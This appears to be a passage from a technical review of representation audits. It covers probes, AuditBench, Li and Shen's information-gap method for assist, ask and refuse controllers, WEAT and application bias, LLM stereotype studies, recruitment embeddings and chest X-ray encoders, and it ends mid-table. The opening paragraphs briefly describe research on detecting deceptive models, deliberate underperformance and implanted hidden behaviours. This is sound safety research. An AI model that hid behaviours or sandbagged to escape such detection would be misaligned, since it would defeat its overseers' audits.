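More robust detectors may not require sparse autoencoders. Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe the 100 main directions in the activations they were probing and to judge which would matter outside the training data. Limiting the probe to the 19 best-rated directions raised AUROC on the insider-trading reports from 0.706 to 0.881, without using any examples from that test. On another test, in which a model deliberately underperforms, AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662. The study covers one model and one training set, but it suggests that readable descriptions can help a probe generalize even when the directions come from a much simpler method than a sparse autoencoder.

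The evidence from safety audits is less encouraging. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models in which researchers implanted hidden behaviours, and an AI agent that tries to uncover them with various tools. Tools that examine a model's internal workings sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that rely only on prompting the model and examining its replies. Some tools that had performed well on their own did not improve the agent's results.

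## Testing whether selected features are enough to choose a response

When a probe on a few features performed badly, the tests in the previous section often couldn't show whether the features or the probe caused the problem. In October 2026, Li and Shen calculated the information gap directly, without a probe, by comparing the best possible controller given only a few features with one given the whole situation.

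For each request, their controller chooses whether a language model should assist, ask for clarification or refuse, and the model then writes the response. Instead of the request's text, the controller receives the on/off state of each of a few sparse-autoencoder features. With two features, it receives one of four codes (00, 01, 10 or 11). In some tests it also receives the text of the policy that governs the request.

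### The procedure

1. List the situations. Each includes a request, the governing policy and the relevant evidence, such as whether the user has authorization.
2. Have the language model write all three kinds of response in every situation, and give each response a loss from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).
3. Take the lowest loss in each situation and average these over all situations. This is the loss of a controller with full information.
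4. Group the situations that look identical to the controller.
5. In each group, find the kind of response with the lowest average loss, and use it for the whole group. Average the resulting losses over all situations.
6. Subtract the result of step 3 from the result of step 5.

For n situations, where L(a, i) is the loss of response a in situation i, the gap is

(1/n) [ Σ_groups minₐ Σ_{i in group} L(a, i) − Σᵢ minₐ L(a, i) ].

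This calculation requires no training. If the gap is positive, no controller with the same input, however sophisticated, can do as well on the same losses as one with full information. The arithmetic is standard, and *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) calls a similar grouping identity "ordinary Bayes-risk bookkeeping".

### Two requests with the same code

In one example from the SmolLM2 language model, two requests fall under the same policy on messages about disability accommodations. The two selected features are off for both requests.

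| Request | Ask | Refuse | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polite acknowledgment, accessible meeting formats and a referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| A fake clinician's letter | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

A controller that can tell the requests apart assists with the first and refuses the second, for an average loss of 0.050. A controller that receives only the code has to treat them alike. Its best choice is to refuse both, for an average loss of 0.3125, which is 0.2625 higher. Choosing at random doesn't help, because its average loss can't be lower than that of the best single response.

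The best shared choice depends on how common each kind of request is. If legitimate requests made up more than four sevenths of the group, the controller would do better to assist with every request, including the fake letters. If legitimate requests made up nine tenths, its average loss would be 0.080, compared with 0.010 under full information. The gap would be only 0.070, although the controller would get every fraudulent request wrong.

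For this reason, Li and Shen also calculate a worst-case measure based on regret, a response's extra loss compared with the best response in the same situation. For this pair, the lowest maximum expected regret the controller can achieve is 0.3, which it incurs in both situations by refusing with probability 4/7 and assisting otherwise.

Li and Shen picked this pair after looking at the data, to illustrate the problem. It doesn't show how often such collisions occur.

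### Conflicts that pairs don't reveal

A representation can safely merge two inputs if one action is best for both, as Sevetlidis (2026) notes in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*. This might suggest that an auditor could check a group by checking every pair in it. Li and Shen give a counterexample:

| Situation | Ask | Refuse | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
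| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is best for situations 1 and 2, assisting for 1 and 3, and refusing for 2 and 3. Each response fails in one situation, so if all three situations have the same code, the average loss is at least 1/3 instead of 0.

If there are three possible responses, an auditor only needs to check groups of up to three situations. When a group has no shared best response, each response is worse than some alternative in at least one of the group's situations. Choosing one such situation for each response is enough to create a conflict, so the smallest conflicting group has no more situations than there are responses. Li and Shen prove that the same limit holds when the auditor tolerates some regret.

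Three situations have the same two-feature code in the Qwen2.5 language model, but the conflict among them comes from losses that were set by rule to produce it. A search for a natural example found one candidate, but its conflict disappeared in tests with new paraphrases, new responses and different instructions to the automatic judge. Three-way conflicts are therefore possible, but there is no evidence yet that they are common in practice.

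The same analysis gives the smallest number of codes an ideal encoder would need. Three are always enough here, one for each best response, and two on/off signals can represent three codes. On 96 situations with human ratings, three codes were still necessary when the controller was allowed a regret of up to 0.20 in every situation. Two were enough at a limit of 0.30, and one at 0.40. Because two well-chosen signals could identify the best response, any large gap with two features comes from which features the controller receives.

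### Results with human ratings

Li and Shen trained two sparse autoencoders on the same activations from SmolLM2, with different random seeds. For each autoencoder, they ranked features by how much each one alone reduced the loss on 144 situations and kept the top two. Two people then rated 528 responses, three for each of 176 situations. Safety and adherence to the policy each counted for 30 percent of the score, usefulness and overall quality for 15 percent each, and factual accuracy for 10 percent.

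Of the 176 situations, 96 came from policy areas that played no part in choosing the features. The other 80 included areas that did.

| Situations | Autoencoder | Gap, features only | Gap, features and policy text | 95% interval with policy text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | First | 0.1484 | 0.1166 | 0.0881 to 0.1420 |
| 96 | Second | 0.1334 | 0.1082 | 0.0862 to 0.1299 |
| 80 | First | 0.0776 | 0.0345 | 0.0181 to 0.0526 |
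| 80 | Second | 0.0990 | 0.0353 | 0.0153 to 0.0594 |

On the 96 situations, the lowest possible loss was 0.186 with full information and 0.303 with the policy text and the first pair of features. Extra input can never increase the gap from the full-information loss, because a controller can ignore that input. Adding the policy text closed only about a fifth of the gap on the 96 situations, but between half and two thirds of it on the 80.

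### What Qwen2.5 and Phi add

The Qwen2.5 tests also measured the accessibility and fitting gaps. Here the controller received features only, and an automatic judge scored the responses.

| Features | Full information | Best possible rule | Best linear rule | Trained linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, from layer 17 | 0.338 | 0.494 | 0.530 | 0.541 |
| 16, from layer 19 | 0.338 | 0.398 | 0.444 | 0.466 |

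With 16 features, the trained rule's excess loss was 0.128. Missing information accounted for 0.060 of this, the restriction to linear rules for 0.047, and imperfect training for 0.022 (these sum to 0.129 because of rounding). Allowing the rule to use products of two features cut the loss from the linear restriction to 0.007. Without better input, the loss from missing information, nearly half of the excess, would remain even with a better rule and perfect training. Supplying the policy text reduced the two information gaps, one from 0.156 to 0.137 and the other from 0.060 to 0.039.

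The Qwen2.5 judge was told which response the policy required, so its scores aren't independent evidence about which response was best. The judges for Phi, a third language model, were not told this. With two features and the policy text, Phi's gaps ranged from 0.033 to 0.056 under one judge and from 0.037 to 0.083 under another. Both judges produced gaps, but their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.36, so they often disagreed about individual responses.

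Phi also shows how features and policy text can work together. On one set of 96 situations, a controller with no information had a gap of 0.1377. Policy text alone did not change the gap, the first pair of features alone reduced it to 0.1110, and the features and text together reduced it to 0.0557. Every policy area contains equal numbers of situations that call for each response, which probably explains why the text did not help by itself. An audit of the features without the policy text would have understated their value.

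### How much the gaps prove

The gaps apply to a very limited input. An on/off signal discards how strongly a feature is active, and the selection method judged features one at a time, so it could miss a pair that works well together. In SmolLM2, with automatic scores on the 96 new situations, the selected pairs had gaps of 0.071 and 0.077. Random pairs averaged 0.077, so the selected features were hardly better than random ones in this test. The two features that varied most had smaller gaps, of 0.047 and 0.051. The results are good evidence against these particular inputs but weak evidence against sparse autoencoders. They also can't show whether the information was lost in the language model, the autoencoder, the selection of features or the conversion to on/off signals.

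The autoencoder may well be part of the problem. The squared reconstruction error of Phi's autoencoders was about 1.5 percent of the activations' squared size on ordinary web text, but 27 to 31 percent on the audit situations, so good reconstruction on general text didn't carry over to the text the controller had to handle. Ranking four layers of Qwen2.5 by reconstruction also gave a different order from ranking them by information gap.

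*The Culture Within* (2026), a study of cultural reasoning, found a similar loss with probes trained to predict whether a model would resist. In Llama, AUROC was 0.62 with the best single feature, 0.72 with all active features and 0.78 with the full activations. In Gemma, the figures were 0.66, 0.79 and 0.83. Using all active features instead of one recovered much, but not all, of the signal.

Noise in the ratings is a more serious problem for the size of the gap. Suppose all three responses have a true loss of 0.5 in every situation, and each rating is independently equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. In seven cases out of eight, at least one rating is too low, so the lowest rating averages 0.425. In a large group the errors cancel out, and each response averages about 0.5. The audit would therefore show a gap of about 0.075, although the true gap is zero.

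Li and Shen prove that if every loss is off by at most r, the gap is off by at most 2r. With n situations, m responses and N independent, unbiased scores for each combination, all the errors stay below

r = √( ln(2nm/α) / (2N) )

with probability at least 1 − α. For 96 situations and three responses, guaranteeing r = 0.05 with 95 percent confidence takes about 1,870 scores per combination. The human study had one response per combination and two raters. Its confidence intervals don't cover this kind of error either, since they come from resampling whole policy areas. With the policy text supplied, all eight areas in the new set had positive gaps, so no resampling could have produced a gap of zero.

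Noise probably doesn't explain most of the result, though. In 93 percent of the 96 new situations, the response with the lowest human loss was the one the policy required, and the raters didn't have that label. If noise had determined the lowest losses, they would have matched the policy far less often. The evidence for a gap on these situations is therefore fairly convincing, but the gap's exact size could change with another set of responses, or with real requests instead of synthetic ones.

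### Why continuous vectors are different

The method depends on several situations having the same code, which stops being true as the number of features grows. The table shows results for SmolLM2's first autoencoder on the 96 new situations, with human ratings and no policy text.

| Features | Different codes | Situations whose code was absent from the 144 used for fitting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
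| 2 | 4 | 0% | 0.148 |
| 4 | 10 | 2% | 0.130 |
| 8 | 17 | 34% | 0.093 |
| 16 | 54 | 99% | 0.028 |
| 32 | 91 | 100% | 0.000 |
| 64 | 96 | 100% | 0.000 |

With 64 features, every situation has its own code, so a lookup table with the right answer for each code brings the gap to zero. But a table built from the 144 fitting situations would have no entry for any of the new codes.

Continuous vectors have this problem from the start because nearly every one is unique. An auditor could group nearby vectors, but this discards information and may create a gap that the original vectors don't have. Li and Shen show that if the expected loss of each response varies by at most w within a group, the true gap is at least the measured gap minus 2w. With a measured gap of 0.12, the true gap is at least 0.06 if w is 0.03, but could be zero if w is 0.06. It is hard to find a w that holds for every vector that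 could fall in the group, including those outside the sample, and low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee one.

Without such a limit, evaluators have to rely on trained readouts and new data. Li and Shen tried this on Qwen2.5 with three kinds of readout. Excess loss on new situations was 0.035 to 0.047 with 64 continuous features, and 0.088 to 0.247 with the 64 main directions of the raw activations. Features did better here than in most of the probing studies in the previous section, but they were compared with a compressed version of the activations.

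### Deficiency as a measure of quality

The audit measures the harm from lost information for one decision. Deficiency, the starting point for Darrin and colleagues' ranking of encoders, covers all decisions at once. The statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced it. In the notation of the first section, the deficiency of U relative to V is

δ(U, V) = min_K max_s ½ Σᵥ | Σᵤ K(v | u) P(u | s) − Q(v | s) |.

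For any decision with losses between 0 and 1, the lowest loss achievable using U is at most δ higher than the lowest achievable using V. *Le Cam Distortion* (2025) applies this to encoders, arguing that limiting an encoder's deficiency relative to the raw input limits how much the loss can increase on every such task.

That guarantee is hard to achieve. If k situations share the same controller code, the best way to recover the situation from the code is to guess, which fails with probability 1 − 1/k. The deficiency is therefore 1 − 1/k, where k is the size of the largest group of situations that share a code. With SmolLM2's first pair of features, the largest group contained 68 of the 96 situations, so the deficiency was 0.985 out of a possible 1. The gap for choosing among three responses was 0.148. Most of the distinctions these features lose would matter only for other decisions.

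Deficiency makes more sense as a training target when an encoder has to serve tasks not yet specified. Van Rooyen and Williamson used it in 2014 to define the quality of general-purpose features. In 2018, Banerjee and Montúfar used it to derive a training objective for compressing the input while trying to preserve performance on later decisions. When a controller has three known responses and an agreed loss, requiring low deficiency is stricter than necessary.

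## Word-vector bias tests and bias in applications

Li and Shen's audit started from the decisions a representation had to support, whereas research on social bias in language technology has more often started from the representation. Developers measured stereotypes in it, reduced them, and assumed that programs built on it would then treat people more fairly. Whether those programs do depends on the application, how researchers measure the stereotypes, and whether they compare different models or change a single one.

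### The Word Embedding Association Test

A word vector is a representation of a word that a program learns from the contexts where it appears in a large body of text. Words with similar contexts get similar vectors. Word2vec and GloVe learn one vector for each word, while fastText also uses fragments of words. Developers feed these vectors into other programs, such as translators and content filters.

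Because the vectors come from human writing, they also pick up its stereotypes. The usual way to measure these stereotypes is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. *Science* published the final version in 2017. WEAT is modelled on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words as fast as they can. Most people are faster when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do.

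WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity. It uses two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. X might contain words about mathematics and Y words about art, while A contains male words and B female ones. The association of a word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over b in B.

The effect size compares the two target sets:

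d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over x in X − mean of s(y, A, B) over y in Y] / standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y.

Suppose "math" has an average similarity of 0.5 with the male words and 0.2 with the female words, so its association is the difference, 0.3. Suppose also that the associations of "algebra", "poetry" and "dance" are 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The two mathematics words average 0.2 and the two art words −0.2, a difference of 0.4. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four values, 0.258, gives an effect size d of 1.55. With long word lists the maximum is close to 2. In GloVe vectors, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found an effect size of 1.50 for flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words, and 1.41 for European American and African American names.

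Because the effect size d is divided by the standard deviation, it measures how cleanly the two sets separate, regardless of the overall strength of the associations. If all four associations in the example were a tenth as strong, d would still be 1.55. A treatment that weakened every association equally would therefore appear to have had no effect.

A large effect size can also arise by chance. Researchers check this by splitting the target words into two new sets in every possible way and counting how often the difference is greater than the observed one. Four words allow only six splits, so even the perfect separation in the example has a one-in-six chance of occurring at random. The usual lists of eight words per set allow 12,870 splits.

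WEAT can confirm a stereotype is present but can't prove it is absent, as *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, according to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024). These weaknesses matter more now that researchers use WEAT to score attempts to remove bias than they did for its original purpose, which was to show that human biases turn up in text.

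### Gaps in precision and recall

Application bias is a difference in how well a program works for different groups, called a subgroup gap. Two common versions are gaps in precision, the share of the program's positive answers that are right, and gaps in recall, the share of true cases it finds. Suppose a hate-speech detector checks one set of tweets about men and another about women, each containing 40 hateful tweets.

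| Tweets about | Flagged | Rightly flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 | 30 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Women | 56 | 36 | 64% | 90% | 75% |

The detector flags 20 harmless tweets about women and 10 about men. It misses 4 hateful tweets about women and 10 about men. F1, a common score that combines precision and recall, is the same for both groups, so it doesn't show these differences. Which gap matters more depends on whether censorship or abuse does more harm.

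### Hundreds of models and no general correlation

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared WEAT with such gaps across hundreds of trained models. They counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence version, but knew of no research confirming that a lower score led to fairer applications.

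They used word2vec and fastText vectors in English and Spanish, and measured bias in two applications. The first was coreference resolution, which includes working out whom a pronoun refers to. The test, WinoBias, contains pairs of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and the same sentence with "she". They measured bias as the difference in performance between sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and sentences that go against them. They ran this test only in English, because grammatical gender in Spanish would reveal the answer. The second application was detecting hate speech in tweets, in both languages. For English, they labelled 10,000 test tweets by hand according to whether they targeted men, women or neither.

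Each experiment had four steps:

1. Train word vectors on ordinary text and calculate the WEAT effect size.
2. Freeze the vectors, train the application on top of them, and measure its gap in precision or recall.
3. Make the vectors less biased or more biased, and take both measurements again.
4. Once there are enough versions, calculate the correlation between the effect size and the gap.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues changed the amount of bias in word vectors in two ways. They edited the training text, deleting sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" to weaken a stereotype or "He was a talented housekeeper" to strengthen it. They also used Attract-Repel, an algorithm that adjusts finished vectors by pulling some pairs of words together and pushing others apart. To reduce bias, it moves "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst". To increase bias, it does the reverse.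 They avoided a better-known method, which removes a "gender direction" from all the vectors, because it could improve the WEAT score without affecting the application. Gonen and Goldberg had found that words keep the same neighbours after this method is applied.

If WEAT were a dependable guide, every experiment would show a clear positive correlation. The results were much more mixed:

| Application and bias | word2vec | fastText |
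|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive for precision and recall | None |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall | None overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Moderate negative for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative for precision under some conditions | Positive for recall, only after text editing |

"None overall" in the second row covers two opposite trends. For recall, the correlation was moderately positive among vectors changed by Attract-Repel and moderately negative among those from edited text, so a developer who relied on WEAT would have been right with only one of the two debiasing methods.

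The choice of embedding method also affected the application, independently of debiasing. Before any changes, English detectors built on fastText had a precision 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women. With word2vec, trained on the same tweets, precision was 4 points lower for hate speech against men than against women.

The Spanish results are weaker evidence because there were fewer versions to compare, and the test had to be corrected. In an earlier translation of WEAT, nearly all the nouns for both science and art, such as *ciencia* and *escultura*, were grammatically feminine. Words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the test was partly measuring grammar. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of the nouns with adjectives that have both masculine and feminine forms.

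### Matching the words to the application

Two tests may also fail to correlate because they measure different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) notes that one WEAT list compares mathematics with the arts, while WinoBias is about occupations such as doctor and secretary. Both involve gender, but a set of vectors could have one stereotype without the other.

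They repeated the English experiments with words taken from each application's own data. For coreference, these were the stereotyped occupations in WinoBias and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they chose words typical of hateful and harmless tweets and of tweets about men and women. They also compared tweets in African American English with tweets in language associated with white speakers. The table gives the range of correlations between the WEAT effect size and gaps in precision, recall and F1, over 45 sets of vectors with different amounts of bias.

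| Application and bias | Vectors | Standard WEAT words | Matched words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | word2vec | −0.16 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Coreference, gender | fastText | −0.22 to −0.08 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | word2vec | −0.15 to −0.03 | −0.11 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, gender | fastText | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.21 |
| Hate speech, race | word2vec | −0.07 to 0.06 | −0.20 to 0.24 |
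| Hate speech, race | fastText | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.09 |

Matching the words changed the result greatly for coreference but made little difference for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference in WinoBias amounts to linking an occupation with a pronoun, which is close to what WEAT measures. A tweet containing a hateful word isn't necessarily hate speech, so detection depends on much more than the similarity between individual words.

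The high correlations come from favorable conditions. Katô and Miyao also used the matched words, plus their nearest neighbours, to make the vectors more or less biased, so they changed the same occupations that both tests examined. This is good evidence that changing those associations changes coreference, but weaker evidence that WEAT could rank unaltered vectors. Even with a WEAT score of zero, the coreference system was still biased, with an F1 gap of about 0.1, perhaps because it had learned stereotypes from its own training data.

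With the standard words, Katô and Miyao didn't reproduce even the moderate correlation that the earlier team found for coreference with word2vec. They generated their vectors with different settings, so the correlation may depend on how researchers vary the bias.

### Stereotypes and decisions in language models

Modern language models compute a new vector for a word each time it appears, so researchers usually measure stereotypes by how likely a model is to give certain answers. The dispute now extends to these models, and three recent studies seem to conflict.

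Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, changed the models themselves. They gave Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3 questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and compared the probabilities of "women" and "men". They then trained each model to give the stereotyped answer a lower probability and the other answer a higher one. One penalty kept the two probabilities close together, and another kept the model's behaviour on neutral prompts close to the original. The average difference between the two probabilities fell from 0.560 to 0.059 in Llama, from 0.614 to 0.092 in Gemma and from 0.418 to 0.029 in Phi. Ordinary unlearning, without the penalty on the difference, reversed the stereotype in Gemma and Phi.

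The team next used the models to predict income, employment and credit risk from tables of personal details written out as text. They either froze the model and trained a linear readout or fine-tuned the whole classifier. They then compared the rate of positive predictions, error rates and accuracy for men and women. Of the 54 differences across models, datasets and measures, 47 became smaller. In sign tests on the fine-tuned models, the reduction was statistically significant for positive predictions and error rates (p = 0.019 for each) but not for accuracy (p = 0.089). These tests treat nine combinations of model and dataset as independent, although the models share three datasets.

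Decisions often improved far less than the models' stereotypes changed. With frozen Llama on the income data, the stereotype measure fell by 89 percent, but the difference in positive predictions only fell from 0.302 to 0.299. The training labels still reflected unequal incomes, and the text stated each person's sex. Combining two methods sometimes worked much better. On the employment data, the difference fell from 0.084 to 0.071 with unlearning alone, to 0.080 when the readout's training data included copies with the gender reversed, and to 0.014 with both. Arzaghi and colleagues say they haven't established a direct relationship between the size of a stereotype and the fairness of decisions.

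In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether biases persist when a user adapts a model with instructions, without changing its weights. They gave WinoBias sentences to models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model linked the occupation to a male pronoun than to a female one, using both its next-word probabilities and its answers to multiple-choice prompts. Across occupations, the two measurements correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. On a separate question-answering test, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

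These correlations show that the pattern of bias persists, but its size can change considerably. In Llama 3 70B, a simple prompt reduced average bias from 22.0 to 9.9 percentage points. Bias was also much greater for ambiguous sentences. In Llama 3 8B, it was 48.7 points for these and 7.3 for sentences with only one correct answer.

The third study, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), used Chilean surnames, some of which suggest membership of the elite. Eight models first estimated a person's university prestige and school type from a surname alone, by dividing 100 points among the possible answers. Elite surnames received 6 to 62 more points for high status than common surnames did. The models then scored 192 invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant appeared with different surnames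 but identical qualifications.

Surnames made almost no difference to these scores. For five models, the effect was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The other three results were borderline or too imprecise to tell, and they showed no consistent advantage for elite names. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, at 62.1 points, but its scores for elite and common names differed by only 0.01 points. The correlation between association and decision bias was 0.20 across the eight models and 0.07 across 80 combinations of model and surname pair.

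With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The decision effects were also so small that there was little for a stereotype score to predict. The result is much better evidence that a strong association can have no effect on a decision than about how to rank models.

| Study | What it compares | What the decision is based on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
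| Arzaghi and colleagues | The same model before and after unlearning | Personal details, with labels that differ by gender | Mostly small improvements |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Occupations within a model, before and after prompting | Sentences, half of them ambiguous | Correlation of at least 0.94 |
| X | Eight models, and pairs of surnames | Full qualifications | Correlations of 0.20 and 0.07 |

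The three results are compatible. A model that links nurses with women before prompting will probably do so afterwards, especially if the sentence contains no other relevant information. Sivakumar and colleagues also used the same sentences and the same measure both times, which avoids the mismatch Katô and Miyao criticized but makes the application very similar to the stereotype test. In X's experiment, the applicant's qualifications were available and the surname was irrelevant, so a model could have learned the stereotype without using it. Arzaghi and colleagues' results can help a developer improve a particular model, but they don't show that a buyer should choose the model with the lowest stereotype score.

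A model's final choices can also look more biased than its probabilities. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) tested six models designed for automated decisions. When one model had to guess who wrote a child's phrase that gave no clue to gender, it gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59 relative to "boy". But 89 percent of its top answers that named a girl or a boy were "girl", because a slight preference is enough to decide each case. Acting only on confident answers can make the bias worse. On questions about gender with no evidence either way, this filter removed many of another model's answers, but 85 percent of the remaining answers were stereotyped, up from 76 percent before filtering.

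Decisions can also be biased in a surprising direction. Five of Havinga's six models slightly favored women over men in yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans and visas, by at most 1.5 percentage points on average. Several of the same models often gave stereotyped answers when evidence was missing, and those answers would have poorly predicted whom their decisions favored.

### Gender in recruitment embeddings

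Another test of a representation is whether a readout can recover a protected attribute such as gender from it, which researchers call leakage. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) compared leakage with the fairness of applicants' scores for nine text-embedding models. They used 24,000 synthetic CVs, each with a short biography and details such as education and experience. Each biography had a complete version and a scrubbed version, which had no names, pronouns or titles that revealed gender.

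Each CV came with a fair suitability score and a gender-biased one. The scoring models learned from the biased scores, since a real employer would rarely have fair ones. To test each model, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys took the 100 applicants with the highest fair scores and calculated what share of the men and what share of the women among them were also in the model's top 100. The recall gap is the difference between those two shares.

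| Measure | Original biographies | Scrubbed biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting gender | 96.9% to 99.5% | 74.5% to 80.2% |
| Best men recovered, average | 93% | 82% |
| Best women recovered, average | 40% | 66% |
| Recall gap | 49 to 63 points | 9 to 21 points |

Guessing gender would be right about half the time, so scrubbing removed a lot of the information but far from all of it. Scrubbing also made the scores much fairer, so for a change this large, less leakage went with fairer decisions.

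Among the nine models with scrubbed text, those that leaked more did not consistently have larger recall gaps. The fastText vectors leaked the least, with 74.5 percent accuracy, but had a recall gap of 19.0 points. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large leaked the most, at 80.2 percent, and had a smaller gap of 15.1 points. Its text-embedding-3-small had the smallest gap, 8.9 points, and was in the middle for leakage. The rank correlation between leakage and the recall gap is −0.32. The correlation between leakage and another measure of unfairness, the difference between the distributions of men's and women's scores, is 0.28. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero with so few models.

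These comparisons are rough. The recall figures imply that the best 100 applicants were 49 men and 51 women, so one person more or less changes the gap by about 2 points. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also tuned each scoring model separately for accuracy and fairness, so the gaps don't depend on the embeddings alone. Still, leakage could be a poor guide here because it measures what a readout can find when trained to predict gender, while a scoring model may use only part of that information, or none. The same distinction matters for medical images, from which encoders can pick up a patient's race.

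Accuracy on the training scores would have been an even worse guide to fairness. With the original biographies, GloVe matched the employer's biased scores most closely, with an average error of 0.029, but it also had the largest recall gap, 62.7 points.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also tried removing gender during training. They added a second readout that predicts gender, then trained the shared layers to predict the suitability score while making gender harder to predict. With the original biographies, this reduced the recall gap for all nine models, to between 19 and 49 points, although scrubbing alone usually reduced it more. Combining the method with scrubbing, rather than scrubbing alone, shrank the gap for five models and widened it for four. For text-embedding-3-small, which had the smallest gap after scrubbing, it rose from 8.9 to 25.2 points.

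## Chest X-ray encoders: encoded race and diagnostic gaps

A simple readout on a trained encoder can often identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists can't do. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared three experienced radiologists with a linear readout on a frozen encoder, using the same 480 X-rays. The readout predicted the patients' sex, age and race more accurately than the radiologists did.

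Training may lead a diagnostic readout to use race as a shortcut if race and diagnosis are correlated in a hospital's records and race is easier to detect in the image than disease. The readout could then miss disease more often in some groups than in others. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported in 2021 that X-ray classifiers more often labeled sick patients as healthy if they were female, young, Black or on low incomes.

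Researchers usually look for encoded race with a probe on the frozen model. As with gender in the recruitment embeddings, a successful probe doesn't show that decisions depend on the attribute. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) make this point about X-rays in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. Suppose an encoder produces two numbers, whose sum indicates disease and whose difference indicates race. Predicting either disease or race requires both numbers, but the sum may carry no information about the difference.

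### Three readouts for Rad-DINO

In August 2026, a team at Imperial College London tested whether stronger encoding of race goes with larger diagnostic gaps. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, used Rad-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays without labels, and MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays from a Boston hospital. They kept the encoder frozen and trained three readouts for eight labels, including pneumonia, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and "no finding":

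- A linear readout uses the 768 numbers that the final layer produces for the whole image.
- A small neural network uses the same 768 numbers.
- Attention pooling uses vectors for the whole image and for each patch, from four layers of the encoder. For each label, it learns how much weight to give to each part of the image. It has about 38 million weights, compared with 0.6 million for the small network.

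For the diagnostic tests, the team resampled the test images to represent each group equally while keeping each disease's original prevalence. Without this step, a gap might reflect the make-up of the dataset rather than the model. Resampling can't add patients, so results for Asian patients remain imprecise in Glocker and colleagues' sample of MIMIC-CXR, where only 4 percent of the scans came from that group.

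The team then froze the readouts and trained separate probes for race, sex and view (the direction from which the X-ray was taken). The table gives AUROCs, and the race column shows how well the probe distinguished Black patients from all others.

| Readout | Average over eight labels | Race probe | Sex probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, final layer | 0.816 | 0.893 | 0.997 |
| Small network, final layer | 0.838 | 0.809 | 0.989 |
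| Attention pooling, layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 | 0.864 | 0.946 | 0.999 |
| Attention pooling, layers 2 to 5 | 0.857 | 0.880 | 0.987 |
| Attention pooling, layers 9 to 12 | 0.865 | 0.951 | 0.999 |

Attention pooling gave the best diagnoses and the strongest encoding of race. Some of the difference in encoding may come from the probes, because the race probe with attention pooling could learn which parts of the image to use, while the other two readouts had only a linear probe on a fixed vector.

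Stronger encoding did not go with larger gaps in diagnostic AUROC between groups. Among the attention-pooling versions, the version using early layers encoded race most weakly but had the largest gaps, for example between races in detecting consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). The version with evenly spaced layers also had some of the largest gaps. Across the three main readouts, no choice consistently reduced the gaps between races. The gaps between views generally shrank from the linear readout to the small network to attention pooling, and differences in encoding can't explain this because the view was almost perfectly readable in every case.

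This is good evidence against using a race probe as a substitute for a fairness test, but it comes from one dataset and one encoder, whose pretraining data overlapped with MIMIC-CXR. Gupta and colleagues don't report a statistical test of whether the gaps differ between readouts. They also measured only AUROC, so the study doesn't show how often each readout would miss disease in practice.

### Equal AUROC, unequal missed diagnoses

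Two groups can have the same AUROC and very different rates of missed diagnosis. Suppose a readout gives ten patients in each group these scores:

| Group | Patients with the disease | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 20, 30, 40, 55, 65 |
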